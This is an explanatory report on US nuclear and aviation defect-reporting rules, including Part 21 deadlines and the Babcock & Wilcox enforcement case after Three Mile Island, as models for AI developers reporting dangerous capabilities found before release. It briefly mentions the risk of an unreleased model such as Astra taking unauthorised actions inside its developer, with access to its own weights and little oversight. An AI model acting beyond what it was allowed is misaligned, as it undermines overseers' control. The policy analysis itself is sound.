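# Defect reporting duties of nuclear and aircraft manufacturers as models for AI developers

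## What is a defect reporting duty, and why compare AI developers with nuclear and aircraft manufacturers?

A defect reporting duty legally requires a manufacturer to tell a regulator about a fault in its product that could cause serious harm, even if the fault has not yet hurt anyone. In the United States, companies that supply parts and services for nuclear power plants have such a duty, as do companies that make aircraft, engines and propellers. In 2026 two leading AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, each announced that a new model had shown hacking abilities that the company would not offer to everyone. Both companies discovered these abilities before release. They were in a similar position to a manufacturer that finds a dangerous fault before shipping a product, so the nuclear and aviation rules are an obvious possible template for AI rules.

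The maker of a product usually learns of a fault first, because it runs the tests and receives the failed parts. It also has commercial reasons to stay silent, since a report may lead to repairs at its own expense, lawsuits or lost orders. Meanwhile, other buyers keep using the product. An operator whose pump has run well for ten years cannot know that an identical pump cracked last month in another state unless somebody tells them. Goodwill between manufacturers and officials may fill part of this gap, but when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote its reporting rule, it told people who had commented on the draft that closer liaison with manufacturers was no substitute for a regulation.

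### Defects and events

Suppose a nuclear plant has two identical valves on parallel pipes, either of which can let in enough water to cool the reactor. One day the first valve sticks, but the second opens and the reactor stays cool. Engineers take the stuck valve apart and find that the supplier made its stem from the wrong alloy, which swells when hot.

Event reporting is a duty to report something that has happened, so the plant owes no report, because it never lost its cooling. Defect reporting does require a report, because the fault could cause a loss of cooling next time. The second valve came from the same supplier and may have the same stem, as may the valves at other plants. If each valve fails on one demand in a thousand for unrelated reasons, both fail on only one demand in a million. But if they share the fault, and the heat that makes the alloy swell occurs on one demand in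 a thousand, both valves stick on that same demand and the backup gives no protection.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces both kinds of duty, and its Office of the Inspector General compared them in *Audit of NRC's Implementation of 10 CFR Part 21* (2011). Part 21, the defect rule, covers the failure of a single component if a defect caused it and it could lead to the loss of a safety function. The NRC's event rules cover actual losses of a safety function from any cause, as well as some conditions that could have prevented a safety function from working. But they exempt the failure of one component when redundant equipment in the same system was ready to do the job, as in the stuck valve example. The auditors found that some plant operators would consider such a failure reportable if a defect caused it, while others would not report the same failure from the same defect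 because no event had occurred.

Early records of AI harms were event reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) noted that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, covered only tangible harms from deployed systems and left out near-misses and anticipated risks. A model that could do something dangerous but had not yet done it would not appear there.

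### The two rules in brief

*Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (10 CFR Part 21, eCFR), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces, binds firms that build, own, operate or supply components for licensed nuclear facilities. It also binds their directors and responsible officers (the executives with authority over the work) as individuals. These firms and individuals must notify the NRC when they obtain information reasonably indicating a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, meaning a loss of safety function that greatly reduces the protection of the public.

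The FAA enforces 14 CFR 21.3, which applies to companies that hold the agency's approval for a design, chiefly the type certificate that covers a whole aircraft, engine or propeller. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), they must report a defect that has caused any of thirteen listed occurrences, such as an engine failure or a fire from a faulty system. They must also report a defect that could cause one of these occurrences if the product has already left the manufacturer's quality system (its documented controls).

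Both rules therefore cover faults that have not yet led to an accident, which is the main reason for choosing them. The FAA's *Manufacturers Reporting Failures, Malfunctions, or Defects* (2010) gives the aim as the "earliest possible notification" of a hazardous condition. The rules are also old enough to have a record, since the aviation rule dates from 1970 and the nuclear one from 1977. Both also deal with products made in many copies, so a fault found in one copy may also be in the others. AI models are an extreme case, because every running copy of a model is the same file.

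### How a model gets from training to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Its developer begins with pretraining, which adjusts a neural network until it predicts a very large body of text well. Post-training then turns the network into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Along the way, the developer saves copies, called snapshots, and tests them. Some tests use a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, because refusals would hide what the model can do.

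AI developers train a model for general skill, then use these tests to find out which particular skills it has gained. Some of the results surprise them. An engineer who specifies a valve, by contrast, knows what it should do before it is made.

If the early results are good, staff start using the model for their own research and coding (internal use), often while training continues. Outside testers may also get access. Release comes last, either to everybody or to a few partners, though some models never leave the company.

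Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, went through these stages in early 2026, according to the safety document published with it, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Signs of strong general ability during training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely. On 24 February it released an early version for internal use. Testing showed that the model could, on its own, find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and restricted it to a small number of partners for defensive use. The company said its safety policy had not required this restriction.

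Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. The model's hacking ability may have been discovered at any point during that period. Anthropic also gave access to outside testers, including government organisations, but it chose whom to tell and when. The danger extended to anyone who used the affected operating systems and browsers, and most of these people were not Anthropic's customers.

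An interval of this length is not unusual. Delaney and colleagues report that companies commonly use their best models internally for weeks or months before release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it in 2023. Its successor, GPT-5, is known to have had three weeks of safety testing by contractors, though OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer.

OpenAI gave a much earlier warning about its 2026 model Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reported that after several days of evaluations, the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, a danger level in its own safety policy. OpenAI would also pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber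 capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI still had not released the model. It planned to do so soon but to limit the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public had several weeks' warning of Astra because OpenAI thought it right to give one.

A faulty valve in a warehouse can't hurt anyone, but an unreleased model could do harm during these weeks because the company may already be using it. The model may have access to the company's code and training systems, and to its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. Staff may also run it with fewer safeguards than the public would get. In September, OpenAI acknowledged that the risk of Astra taking unauthorised actions applied to internal development as well as external deployment. Some weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing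 model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had described work to strengthen the company's safeguards across all stages of training.

### Why outsiders see so little

Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a regulator could not reliably find these things out for itself. Users complain about a released model, researchers probe it and competitors study it, regardless of what its maker publishes, but outsiders learn about internal use only if the company discloses it. Kwon and Casper see the problem as circular, because a regulator needs information to exercise oversight and needs oversight to compel the information.

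In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) describe reasons developers have to withhold information about models they use internally. Details of a new model can alert competitors to a training run long before release. An account of how staff use the model may reveal working methods, and an admission that it runs with little human oversight can attract unwelcome attention from the public and regulators. They think confidential reports to officials and redacted summaries for the public would address most of these concerns, but concede that this would not remove the risk that officials will dislike what they read.

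Developers also have reasons to disclose, since disclosure earns trust and outsiders sometimes catch what staff have missed. Charnock and colleagues cite a researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

All of this is an argument from incentives, and it does not show that any developer has concealed a dangerous capability. With Mythos Preview and Astra, both companies published what they had found. But outsiders would probably hear only about cases like these, so they are little evidence of how often developers conceal what they find.

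Other AI developers, like governments, lack this information. Kolt and colleagues propose sending them evidence of dangerous capabilities too, so that they can adjust their own safety measures. A competitor training a similar model is in much the same position as a second nuclear plant with the same defective valve.

### Four questions for the comparison

How much of the nuclear and aviation rules could carry over to AI depends on what must be reported, when the reporting deadline starts to run, whether the duty applies before release, and who checks compliance.

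The hardest part of the duty to settle is what must be reported. A nuclear supplier can compare a part with the purchase contract or the approved design, and an aircraft manufacturer can consult a list of bad outcomes. No contract specifies what Mythos Preview should be unable to do, and Anthropic has pointed out that the same ability makes it both dangerous and valuable for defence.

The reporting period starts under the nuclear rule when the document that first identifies the problem is complete, and under the aviation rule when the manufacturer determines that there is a problem. For Mythos Preview, the starting point might be the early signs in training or the first test that produced a working attack. For Astra, it might be the first worrying result or the conclusion that OpenAI reached some days later.

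The FAA tells manufacturers that they need not report a defect they find while the product is still inside their quality system. Applied literally to AI, that exemption would probably cover all six weeks when Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview before it was announced. A reporting duty would therefore have to apply before release to cover the cases that prompt the comparison.

The NRC can also check what companies report. Part 21 requires suppliers to open their records to the agency, and Kwon and Casper point out that the NRC also has inspectors at nuclear facilities, with access to monitoring data. California and New York have passed laws that require some reports on the internal use of AI models, but Kwon and Casper found no independent way to verify those reports in either state's laws, so regulators there would largely have to trust the developer's summary.

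## What must a nuclear supplier report, and by when?

Section 206 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 places the nuclear reporting duty on directors and responsible officers as individuals. They must notify the NRC immediately if they obtain information about a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, or about a failure to comply with the law or the NRC's rules relating to such hazards. The only exception is when they actually know that the NRC already has adequate information.

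A duty to report "immediately" is hard to apply on its own, because an engineer who has just seen a part fail a test often can't tell whether the fault is dangerous. Part 21 turns the duty into a procedure with definitions and deadlines.

### Who has to report

According to the June 2026 text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, Part 21 covers plant operators and builders, and applicants for their licences. It also covers firms that seek or hold the NRC's approval for a reactor design, and any firm doing business in the United States that supplies a "basic component" to a licensed facility. A responsible officer, such as the president or a vice-president, may authorise a colleague to notify the NRC but remains responsible for the notification.

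Plant operators can also meet their duty under Part 21 by evaluating a possible defect and reporting it appropriately under the NRC's event rules. A similar provision covers plants under construction. Component suppliers have no such alternative, so the Part 21 procedure matters most to them.

### From deviation to defect

Suppose a company makes shaft seals for the pumps that would inject cooling water into a reactor after a pipe break. The purchase contract requires each seal to stay tight for 30 days in water at 150°C. A technician tests a seal from a batch already delivered to customers, and the seal hardens and leaks after 12 days.

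The seal is a basic component. At most nuclear plants, this term means any structure, system or component, or part of one, that affects a safety function needed for at least one of three purposes:

- keeping the reactor's coolant inside its pressure boundary
- shutting the reactor down and keeping it safely shut down
- preventing or limiting accidents that could expose people outside the site to radiation at levels specified in NRC rules.

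Safety-related services, including design, analysis, inspection, testing and consulting, also count as basic components. A laboratory that certified the rubber for these seals could therefore have to file its own reports.

The early leak is a deviation, meaning a departure from the technical requirements in the purchase contract or in an approved reactor design. A seal that was a millimetre too thick would also be a deviation. An engineer can find a deviation by comparing the part with the contract, without knowing anything about reactors.

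A deviation in a delivered component becomes a defect only if an evaluation shows that it could create a substantial safety hazard. A hazard is substantial only if the loss of safety function causes a "major reduction" in public protection. Part 21 sets no numerical threshold for "major", so the company has to make an engineering judgement.

Whether a deviation is a defect depends on how the plant uses the part. If a plant needs its injection pumps for only two days after a pipe break, a seal that leaks on the twelfth day does not reduce protection. The company would keep a record of its evaluation but would not have to report the deviation. But if the pumps must run for 30 days and all have seals from the same batch, they could all fail at about the same time while the reactor still needs water, so the same deviation would be a defect.

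Some defects involve no deviation. Suppose the buyer made a mistake and the water around the pumps would actually reach 180°C. Every seal could then meet its contract and still fail. Part 21 partly covers such cases, because a defect also includes any condition involving a basic component that could contribute to exceeding a safety limit in the plant's operating licence. An error or omission in an approved reactor design also counts if an evaluation shows that it could create a substantial safety hazard. However, the deadline for evaluation applies only to deviations and failures to comply, so Part 21, read literally, sets no time limit for evaluating a dangerous condition that breaks no requirement.

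### The deadlines

The reporting period starts at "discovery", when the company completes the document that first identifies the deviation. If the technician sees the seal leak on Monday 23 February 2026 and a quality engineer finishes writing up the problem on Monday 9 March, discovery takes place on 9 March. Part 21 sets no limit on the time between seeing the leak and completing the document.

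If the company uses all the time available after that, the dates are as follows.

| Step | Time limit | Latest date for the seals |
|---|---|---|
| The company finishes its evaluation | 60 days after discovery | Friday 8 May |
| A director or responsible officer learns of the defect | 5 working days after the evaluation | Friday 15 May |
| The company first notifies the NRC, by fax or telephone | 2 days after the director or officer learns of it | Sunday 17 May |
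| The company sends the NRC a written report | 30 days after the director or officer learns of it | Sunday 14 June |

The NRC first hears of the seals 69 days after discovery and 83 days after the technician saw the leak. The 69 days consist of 60 for the evaluation, seven for five working days and a weekend, and two for the notification. A public holiday during the five working days would add at least another day. The two-day limit includes weekends, but the NRC's operations centre answers its telephones around the clock. Fax is still the preferred method, and the sender should ring to check that it has arrived.

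These deadlines are outer limits. The company must evaluate the deviation and tell a director or officer "as soon as practicable", so a supplier that could have finished in a week has no right to wait 60 days. Directors and officers also have their own duty to notify the NRC when they obtain information reasonably indicating a defect. A vice-president who saw alarming test results in March could hardly rely on the May deadline, particularly as section 206 requires immediate notice. But she could point out that a deviation is not a defect until somebody has evaluated it. The wording of Part 21 does not clearly settle the matter.

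Some evaluations take longer than 60 days. For example, the seal maker may need to repeat a 30-day test several times. In that case, it must send the NRC a written interim report by 8 May that describes the deviation and gives an end date for the evaluation. Part 21 does not limit how late this date may be, and the later deadlines in the table do not apply until the evaluation ends.

Oddly, a company that is still unsure about its seals must send the NRC an interim report by 8 May, while one that confirms a serious hazard on that day has until 17 May to write. But without the interim report, a supplier could put off contacting the NRC by continuing to test. OpenAI was similarly unsure about Astra in August 2026, and Part 21 shows that a regulator can require a report at that stage.

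### When the supplier cannot judge the hazard

The seal maker may not know how long each plant needs its pumps to run. If it decides that it cannot do the evaluation, it must inform its purchasers or the affected plants within five working days so that they can do it instead. It does not have to send the NRC a copy of the message.

The transfer lets people who know how the part is used make the decision, but it can also add a long delay. Part 21 sets no separate deadline for suppliers to decide that they cannot evaluate a deviation. Suppose the seal maker decides this on 8 May, the last day of its 60, and tells a pump manufacturer on 15 May. Even if the pump manufacturer writes up the problem that day, it has its own 60 days for evaluation, then five working days and another two days. The NRC might not hear of the problem until 23 July, 136 days after the seal maker discovered it.

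That calculation assumes that the seal maker need not file an interim report if it tells its customers, which is open to dispute, and that neither company could practicably have acted sooner. Still, plants buy pumps from manufacturers, who buy seals from seal makers, who buy rubber from suppliers, so information about a fault may need to pass through several companies before it reaches one that can assess it.

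### Ordinary goods and purchase contracts

Nuclear plants also use parts that were not made for nuclear safety work, such as standard bolts and relays. Part 21 calls these "commercial grade items" and exempts their suppliers. Before such an item can serve as a basic component, a company must put it through "dedication", an acceptance process that gives reasonable assurance that the item will do its safety job.

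To dedicate an item, the company first identifies its critical characteristics, the features of its design, material and performance that matter for safety. For a bolt, these might be its dimensions, alloy and strength. The company then checks them by inspection, testing or analysis, and may also survey the manufacturer, watch part of the production or study the item's past performance. An item with a critical characteristic that nobody can verify after production does not qualify as commercial grade, and has to come from a manufacturer with a nuclear quality assurance programme.

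The manufacturer, the plant or a third company can dedicate the item. Whoever does so must identify and evaluate deviations in it, report defects and keep records that the NRC can audit. A bolt factory may therefore have these duties for the bolts it dedicates itself but not for those it sells from its catalogue.

This arrangement is reasonable because a bolt maker may not know that its bolts have gone into a reactor. But the bolt maker is also the company most likely to learn that a month's production came from bad steel, and Part 21 does not require it to tell anyone. It may report voluntarily, and the NRC will keep its identity confidential as far as the law allows. The NRC can grant other exemptions case by case if they would not endanger life, property or national security and are otherwise in the public interest.

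A company covered by Part 21 must tell its suppliers when they are covered too. Since 6 January 1978, every purchase contract for a nuclear facility or basic component has had to specify, where applicable, that Part 21 applies. If a plant orders a pump as a basic component, the contract must include this clause, and so must the pump manufacturer's contract for the seal if it buys the seal as a basic component. The seal maker then could not easily claim that it did not know its product had a nuclear use.

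Employees are usually the first to see a fault, so companies must inform them of the duty by posting section 206, Part 21 and their own reporting procedures in a conspicuous place at their US premises. If this is impracticable, they can post section 206 with a notice that describes the other documents, states where to find them and names the person who receives reports.

### Reports, records and inspections

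The written report must give the following information, as far as the company knows it:

- the name and address of the person informing the NRC
- the affected facility or component, and the firm that built or supplied it
- the nature of the defect and the hazard that it creates or could create
- the date on which the company obtained the information
- the number and location of the affected components, including any still in production or awaiting delivery
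- the corrective action, who is responsible for it and how long it will take
- any advice to purchasers or plants.

The number and location of the components help the NRC find other plants with the same problem. The date lets it check whether the company reported on time. Officials can also demand more information from a company because of someone else's report. If a pump manufacturer reported the bad seals, for instance, the NRC could question the seal maker.

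However, a company does not have to evaluate a defect or notify the NRC if its director or responsible officer actually knows that the agency has received written notice of it. The seal maker could not rely on a rumour that another firm had probably reported the seals.

Companies must also keep their evaluations for at least five years, including those that found no substantial safety hazard. Without these records, the NRC could not check a supplier's claim that a deviation was harmless. The NRC may inspect records, premises, activities and components, so it could read the seal maker's reasons for deciding that a 12-day seal was safe and compare them with the test results.

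Suppliers must keep notifications sent to purchasers for five years, and a record of who bought each basic component for ten years after delivery. Purchaser records for approved reactor designs must be kept for 15 years. Parts can stay in service for longer than that, so if the seal maker discovered in 2026 that it had used the wrong rubber in 2012, it might no longer have a list of the plants to warn.

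### Penalties

Part 21 treats individuals more leniently than licensed companies. A supplier's directors and officers face a civil penalty if they "knowingly and consciously" fail to give the required notice. This test applies to people whom the NRC's separate rules on deliberate misconduct do not cover. If the seal maker's vice-president learned of the defect on 15 May and decided to keep quiet, she would meet the test. She would probably not meet it if her quality manager had hidden the evaluation from her. The requirement to tell a director or officer within five working days is meant to prevent such concealment, and it also makes it harder for them to claim ignorance.

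Plant operators and other licensees face civil penalties for failing to give notice or breaking any other applicable requirement of Part 21, even unknowingly. So do licence applicants and companies that seek or hold approval for a reactor design. The seal maker is in none of these groups, so under Part 21's penalty section only its directors and officers would risk a fine, and only for a knowing failure. If the company missed a deadline through carelessness, nobody could be fined under that section. The NRC can also take enforcement action against companies that dedicate commercial items, although Part 21 does not specify a fine for them.

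Part 21 refers to section 234 of the Atomic Energy Act for the amounts of the NRC's civil penalties. Section 223 adds criminal sanctions for wilful violations of the main duties in Part 21, including those on evaluation, notification, contracts, inspection and records, and for attempts and conspiracies to violate them. The quality manager who hid the evaluation might therefore face prosecution, even though the civil penalty for individuals applies only to directors and responsible officers.

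### Changes in 2026

Part 21 is under revision. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, gave the NRC nine months to propose a wholesale revision of its regulations and 18 months to finish it. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists the resulting rules as of March 2026, and three of them affect Part 21.

One of them, the Sunset Rule, is complete and gives many NRC regulations an expiry date. In Part 21, one minor provision will expire on 8 January 2027 unless the NRC extends it. Under that provision, only written interpretations by the NRC's General Counsel bind the agency. Another rule, on licensing very small reactors, was still a proposal in March.

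On 30 March 2026 the NRC also amended Part 21 to extend the reporting duty to plants and designs licensed under Part 53, a new set of rules. *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell, 2026) describes Part 53 as a voluntary alternative way to license commercial reactors. For these plants, the amendments define a basic component more simply, as any safety-related structure, system or component, or a part of one. They did not change the main time limits. An earlier version, in the NRC's *Part 21—Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*, also allows 60 days for evaluation and five working days for telling a director or officer.

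The remaining rule on the list could matter more. The NRC announced it on 11 September 2026 as part of a broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists the rule's aims, including to "clarify and update defect and noncompliance reporting requirements". The NRC also intends to update its rules on reporting non-emergency events and to reduce routine reporting and record-keeping. These changes could affect definitions, deadlines or the records suppliers must keep, or they could do little more than clarify the wording.

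The public has 30 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. In February, the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) scheduled the proposal for 7 May and the final rule for 23 November, exactly 18 months after the executive order. The proposal came out about four months late, so the November date now looks hard to meet. The existing definitions and deadlines apply until a final rule takes effect.

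## How has the nuclear duty been enforced, and how much goes unreported?

In 1980 the NRC fined Babcock & Wilcox, which designed the reactor at Three Mile Island, $100,000 for failing to evaluate and report safety problems. Its engineers had known about these problems before the 1979 accident. The NRC has been more lenient with nuclear plants. In 2011 auditors found that for at least eight years it had not fined any plant for failing to report a defect, although its own staff had recently found 24 apparent cases.

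### The warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, and coolant began to escape. The operators shut off the emergency pumps, which force water into the reactor to replace lost coolant. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the official inquiry into the later accident, they apparently relied on the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure. The level was rising, which would normally mean the reactor had plenty of water. But the open valve was at the top of this tank, so water rose towards the leak while the reactor was losing coolant.

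The reactor was running at only about a tenth of full power, and the leak ended after about 20 minutes, when a second valve closed off the first. There were no serious consequences. A month later, an operator at the same plant bypassed the emergency pumps during another incident.

Several Babcock & Wilcox employees wrote memos about these events, which an NRC inspector later examined. On 1 November 1977 J. J. Kelly, a principal engineer, brought up the guidance that customers received on using the pumps. A colleague wrote about operator training later that month. On 9 February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed the analysis of emergency cooling systems, warned that if the reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have lost its covering of water, with possible damage to the fuel. A week later he recommended procedures for deciding when to stop the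 pumps. In August another manager was still following up Dunn's concerns, and the plants had received no new instructions.

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, this time with the reactor close to full power. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators thought the system was filling up and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak lasted more than two hours. The cladding, the metal tubing that holds the fuel, failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods.

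The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the pumps would have prevented the damage to the core, even with the valve open, if the operators had not reduced the flow. It also concluded that Babcock & Wilcox could have prevented the accident by heeding Dunn's warning. Relief valves had already stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants, and the company had not told its customers.

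Babcock & Wilcox knew how to report a defect. On 7 April 1978, two months after Dunn's first memo, it opened a formal safety concern about its analysis of a different small leak. Five days later the licensing manager decided the problem was reportable, and the company sent the NRC a Part 21 report naming the affected plants. By 25 April a press release had announced new operating procedures and limits at seven reactors, including both at Three Mile Island. Nobody had opened a formal safety concern about Dunn's warning, which also involved a small leak.

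The NRC had also received warnings. In January 1978 one of its officials pointed out that operators were likely to make this kind of mistake. C. Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, analysed the misleading water level more than a year before the accident. The NRC, one of its advisory committees and Babcock & Wilcox all received his work, but none of them alerted the plants. The NRC might therefore have overlooked a report from Babcock & Wilcox as well. But the company's formal report in April 1978 had led to changes within two weeks, so a report about Dunn's concern would probably have had a better chance of prompting action than another memo.

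### The case against Babcock & Wilcox

In September 1979 the NRC inspector spent 30 hours at Babcock & Wilcox examining how it complied with Part 21. Under the company's procedure, any employee who identified a potential safety concern had to fill in a form, which started a formal evaluation. The company had evaluated 138 safety items since 1973. But the staff dealing with Dunn's concern did not put it through the procedure because they had informally judged it not significant enough, which was the question the evaluation should have answered.

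The inspector also faulted the procedure itself for setting no time limit on evaluations and for having staff notify the affected plants before the NRC. In its purchase orders, Babcock & Wilcox instructed suppliers to report deviations to the company and let it notify the NRC. This tended to stop suppliers from evaluating and reporting defects themselves, which Part 21 required them to do.

The NRC's *Notice of Noncompliance* (1980), dated 10 April, accused Babcock & Wilcox of mishandling four problems, all concerning small coolant leaks. The company denied all four accusations on 20 May (Babcock & Wilcox, 1980).

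| Problem | When the company knew | Its response |
|---|---|---|
| Operators lacked adequate instructions for keeping the emergency pumps running | November 1977 | It issued new guidance and set up special training after the accident |
| Nobody had analysed certain leaks at Davis-Besse with a lower setting for the backup water supply | November 1978 | It reviewed the matter in December 1978 and expected little effect on fuel temperature |
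| Nobody had analysed leaks with the main coolant pumps running | November 1978 | It did the analysis in January 1979 and found that this was not the worst case |
| The company had not put Michelson's report through its Part 21 procedure | May 1978 | Its later analysis found no outstanding issues in the report |

The first item shows that the NRC interpreted "defect" broadly enough to include missing instructions, even when no part of the reactor was faulty. The instructions also took little time to supply. Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had sent out additional guidance by 4 April 1979, a week after the accident and almost 14 months after Dunn's first memo.

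On the third item, Babcock & Wilcox pointed out that the whole industry and the NRC had assumed leaks were most dangerous with the main pumps off. It had also assumed that the pumps would stay either on or off throughout a leak. Later in 1979, further analysis showed that a problem could arise if the pumps stopped partway through. The company promptly told the NRC, which imposed new requirements on all pressurised water reactors, the type used at Three Mile Island. The company called this a separate concern, but it came out of further work on the same kind of leak.

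### How the NRC calculated the penalty

The NRC based the penalty on section 21.21 of Part 21, which covers evaluation and notification. It treated each day of noncompliance as a separate violation, at $5,000 a day, and counted 115 days from 4 December 1978 to the day of the accident, for a total of $575,000. But the Atomic Energy Act limited the total penalty to $25,000 in any 30-day period. The 115 days ran into a fourth such period, so the NRC proposed $100,000. By comparison, the President's Commission estimated that the accident would cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the reactor could be repaired.

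The NRC accused the company of failing to evaluate and report the problems and of lacking adequate procedures to ensure it did so. It did not divide the penalty between the two. However, all four accusations concerned problems that had not gone through the company's Part 21 procedure when they should have. The notice did not name any director or officer who had received a completed evaluation and decided not to report the problem. The case was therefore mainly about faulty evaluation, which led to a failure to notify.

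The 1980 Babcock & Wilcox case is an awkward precedent. Part 21's current penalty section provides fines only for directors and officers who knowingly fail to notify the NRC, not for an ordinary supplier, but in 1980 the NRC fined the company itself without alleging that anybody had knowingly withheld a report. Babcock & Wilcox chose not to contest the penalty, saying that proceedings would be slow and expensive and would take up the time of critical staff. It sent a cheque for the full $100,000 but described it as payment for the second and third items only, so it did not admit or pay for its failure to pass on the warning from Davis-Besse.

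By then Babcock & Wilcox had changed its procedure to require employees to report anything discovered in their work that "has or may have safety implications". All the nuclear division's staff had attended training sessions, and managers had issued a directive with time limits for evaluations. The company still argued that it had to rely on individual engineers to tell an undefined safety question from a substantial hazard.

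In July the NRC (1980) acknowledged the cheque and accepted that the procedures had improved, but asked that they also specify a maximum time for evaluations and require prompt notification once a hazard was likely to be reportable. The NRC was also concerned that the company's procedure could delay a report by making staff work out who would pay for the evaluation and any follow-up work.

### Other cases against suppliers

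Penalties against other suppliers are hard to count. The NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Non-Licensees* collects significant actions since 1996 against firms such as contractors and holders of design approvals, and against their employees. These actions include notices of violation, fines and orders. The index lists cases by name rather than by the rule broken, so it gives no total for Part 21.

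According to the NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2022, the agency took 73 escalated actions that year under all its regulations. Users of nuclear materials, such as hospitals, accounted for 56 of them and operating reactors for 14. The agency proposed penalties in 18 cases, totalling $283,100, an average of about $15,700. The total includes a single $96,000 penalty against the Air Force Medical Readiness Agency. The Babcock & Wilcox penalty was large by comparison, even without adjusting for inflation.

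Even when the NRC imposes no fine, one of its branches inspects component manufacturers, including how they apply Part 21, and follows up on allegations about them. When auditors examined the agency's routine inspections of nuclear plants in 2010, those inspections did not include a similar check on Part 21.

### The 2011 audit

The NRC Office of the Inspector General examined whether nuclear plant operators, who then ran 104 reactors, were reporting defects in equipment they had installed. The audit did not test whether suppliers were reporting. Between July and December 2010, the auditors interviewed officials, inspectors and industry representatives, and studied reports and control room logs.

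Much of the evidence came from licensee event reports, the written accounts that plants send the NRC after certain failures and accidents. In mid-2009, NRC inspectors found possible unreported defects at one plant, and agency staff began checking event reports for more. For December 2009 to September 2010, they found 24 event reports with Part 21 implications that the plants had not reported under that rule.

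The auditors also checked event reports from June 2009 to June 2010 themselves. They found 11 that described apparent reportable defects but did not mention any Part 21 evaluation or report. NRC staff agreed on five of these. For the other six, they either disagreed or could not tell from the information available. The two searches overlapped by seven months, so adding the 24 and the 11 could count some reports twice.

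In all these cases the NRC already knew that something had gone wrong, because it had an event report. It lacked the plant's evaluation of whether a defect was responsible and could create a substantial safety hazard. The agency could find some defects by reading the event reports closely, as its staff did here, but not when a defective part failed without causing a reportable event.

Failures of safety-related components that fall below the threshold for event reporting appear to be common. The auditors read the logs of three reactor control rooms for the last quarter of 2009 and found several such failures for every one that the plants reported. They did not say how many involved defects, and many parts presumably failed from ordinary wear.

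Interviews suggested that many plants would not have reported the defects either. The NRC stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and four of the seven senior ones interviewed said that operators would check whether a failure was reportable as an event and, if it was not, do no separate evaluation under Part 21. Some industry representatives said that this was their standard practice. The auditors calculated that operators of at least 28 percent of the fleet, or about 29 reactors, did not report defects unless the event rules also required a report.

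The 28 percent is the share of reactors whose operators followed this practice. The auditors did not calculate the share of defects that went unreported, which would have required counting all the reportable defects at US plants.

By their count, plants filed about 40 reports in 1998 and ten or fewer a year after 2001, including defects reported through event reports. In ten months, NRC staff found 24 apparent unreported cases, more than plants had reported in any full year since 2001. A full evaluation might have found that some of the 24 were not defects, but the comparison suggests that failure to report was not rare.

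### Why plants stopped reporting

The auditors traced the problem to a 1991 amendment to Part 21. The NRC made the change partly to keep plants from having to report the same defect twice, by letting them evaluate and report defects under the event rules instead.

The wording left unclear whether a plant that had correctly found a failure not reportable under the event rules still had to consider whether the part contained a defect that could cause a loss of safety function in the future. The NRC's official explanation of the amendment suggested that it did not, because evaluating the failure under the event rules was enough to satisfy Part 21.

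In guidance from October 2000, the NRC told plants that the only defects they might have to report under Part 21 but not under the event rules were those in "parts on the shelf", meaning uninstalled spares. But section 206 requires reports of dangerous defects whether or not they have caused an event. The auditors concluded that the guidance conflicted with the statute.

Reports fell after 2001, soon after the new guidance, which fits this explanation. But plants had already reported far fewer defects in 1999 and 2000 than in 1998, so the guidance cannot explain the whole decline.

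NRC staff were also confused. One resident inspector told the auditors that an event evaluation fulfilled the plant's Part 21 duty. Another thought that Part 21 was more the supplier's responsibility than the plant's. Regional staff had asked headquarters for a clear answer, but managers replied that this was difficult to give because the rule and guidance had led to several interpretations. A record of public meetings from 1977 contained useful guidance. Agency staff agreed that it was still valid, but newer staff rarely used it because of its age and awkward question-and-answer format.

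Routine inspections did not correct the problem. The NRC had a written procedure for checking defect reporting at operating plants, but its baseline inspection programme, which sets out the routine checks, did not refer to it. Senior resident inspectors knew about the procedure, but nothing prompted them to use it.

When inspectors found possible violations, the NRC chose not to cite or fine the plants while the guidance remained contradictory. One potential violation had been unresolved for two years. For at least eight years, the agency had imposed no civil penalties or other significant sanctions on plants for failing to report defects. Given the auditors' findings, the lack of sanctions is weak evidence that plants were complying.

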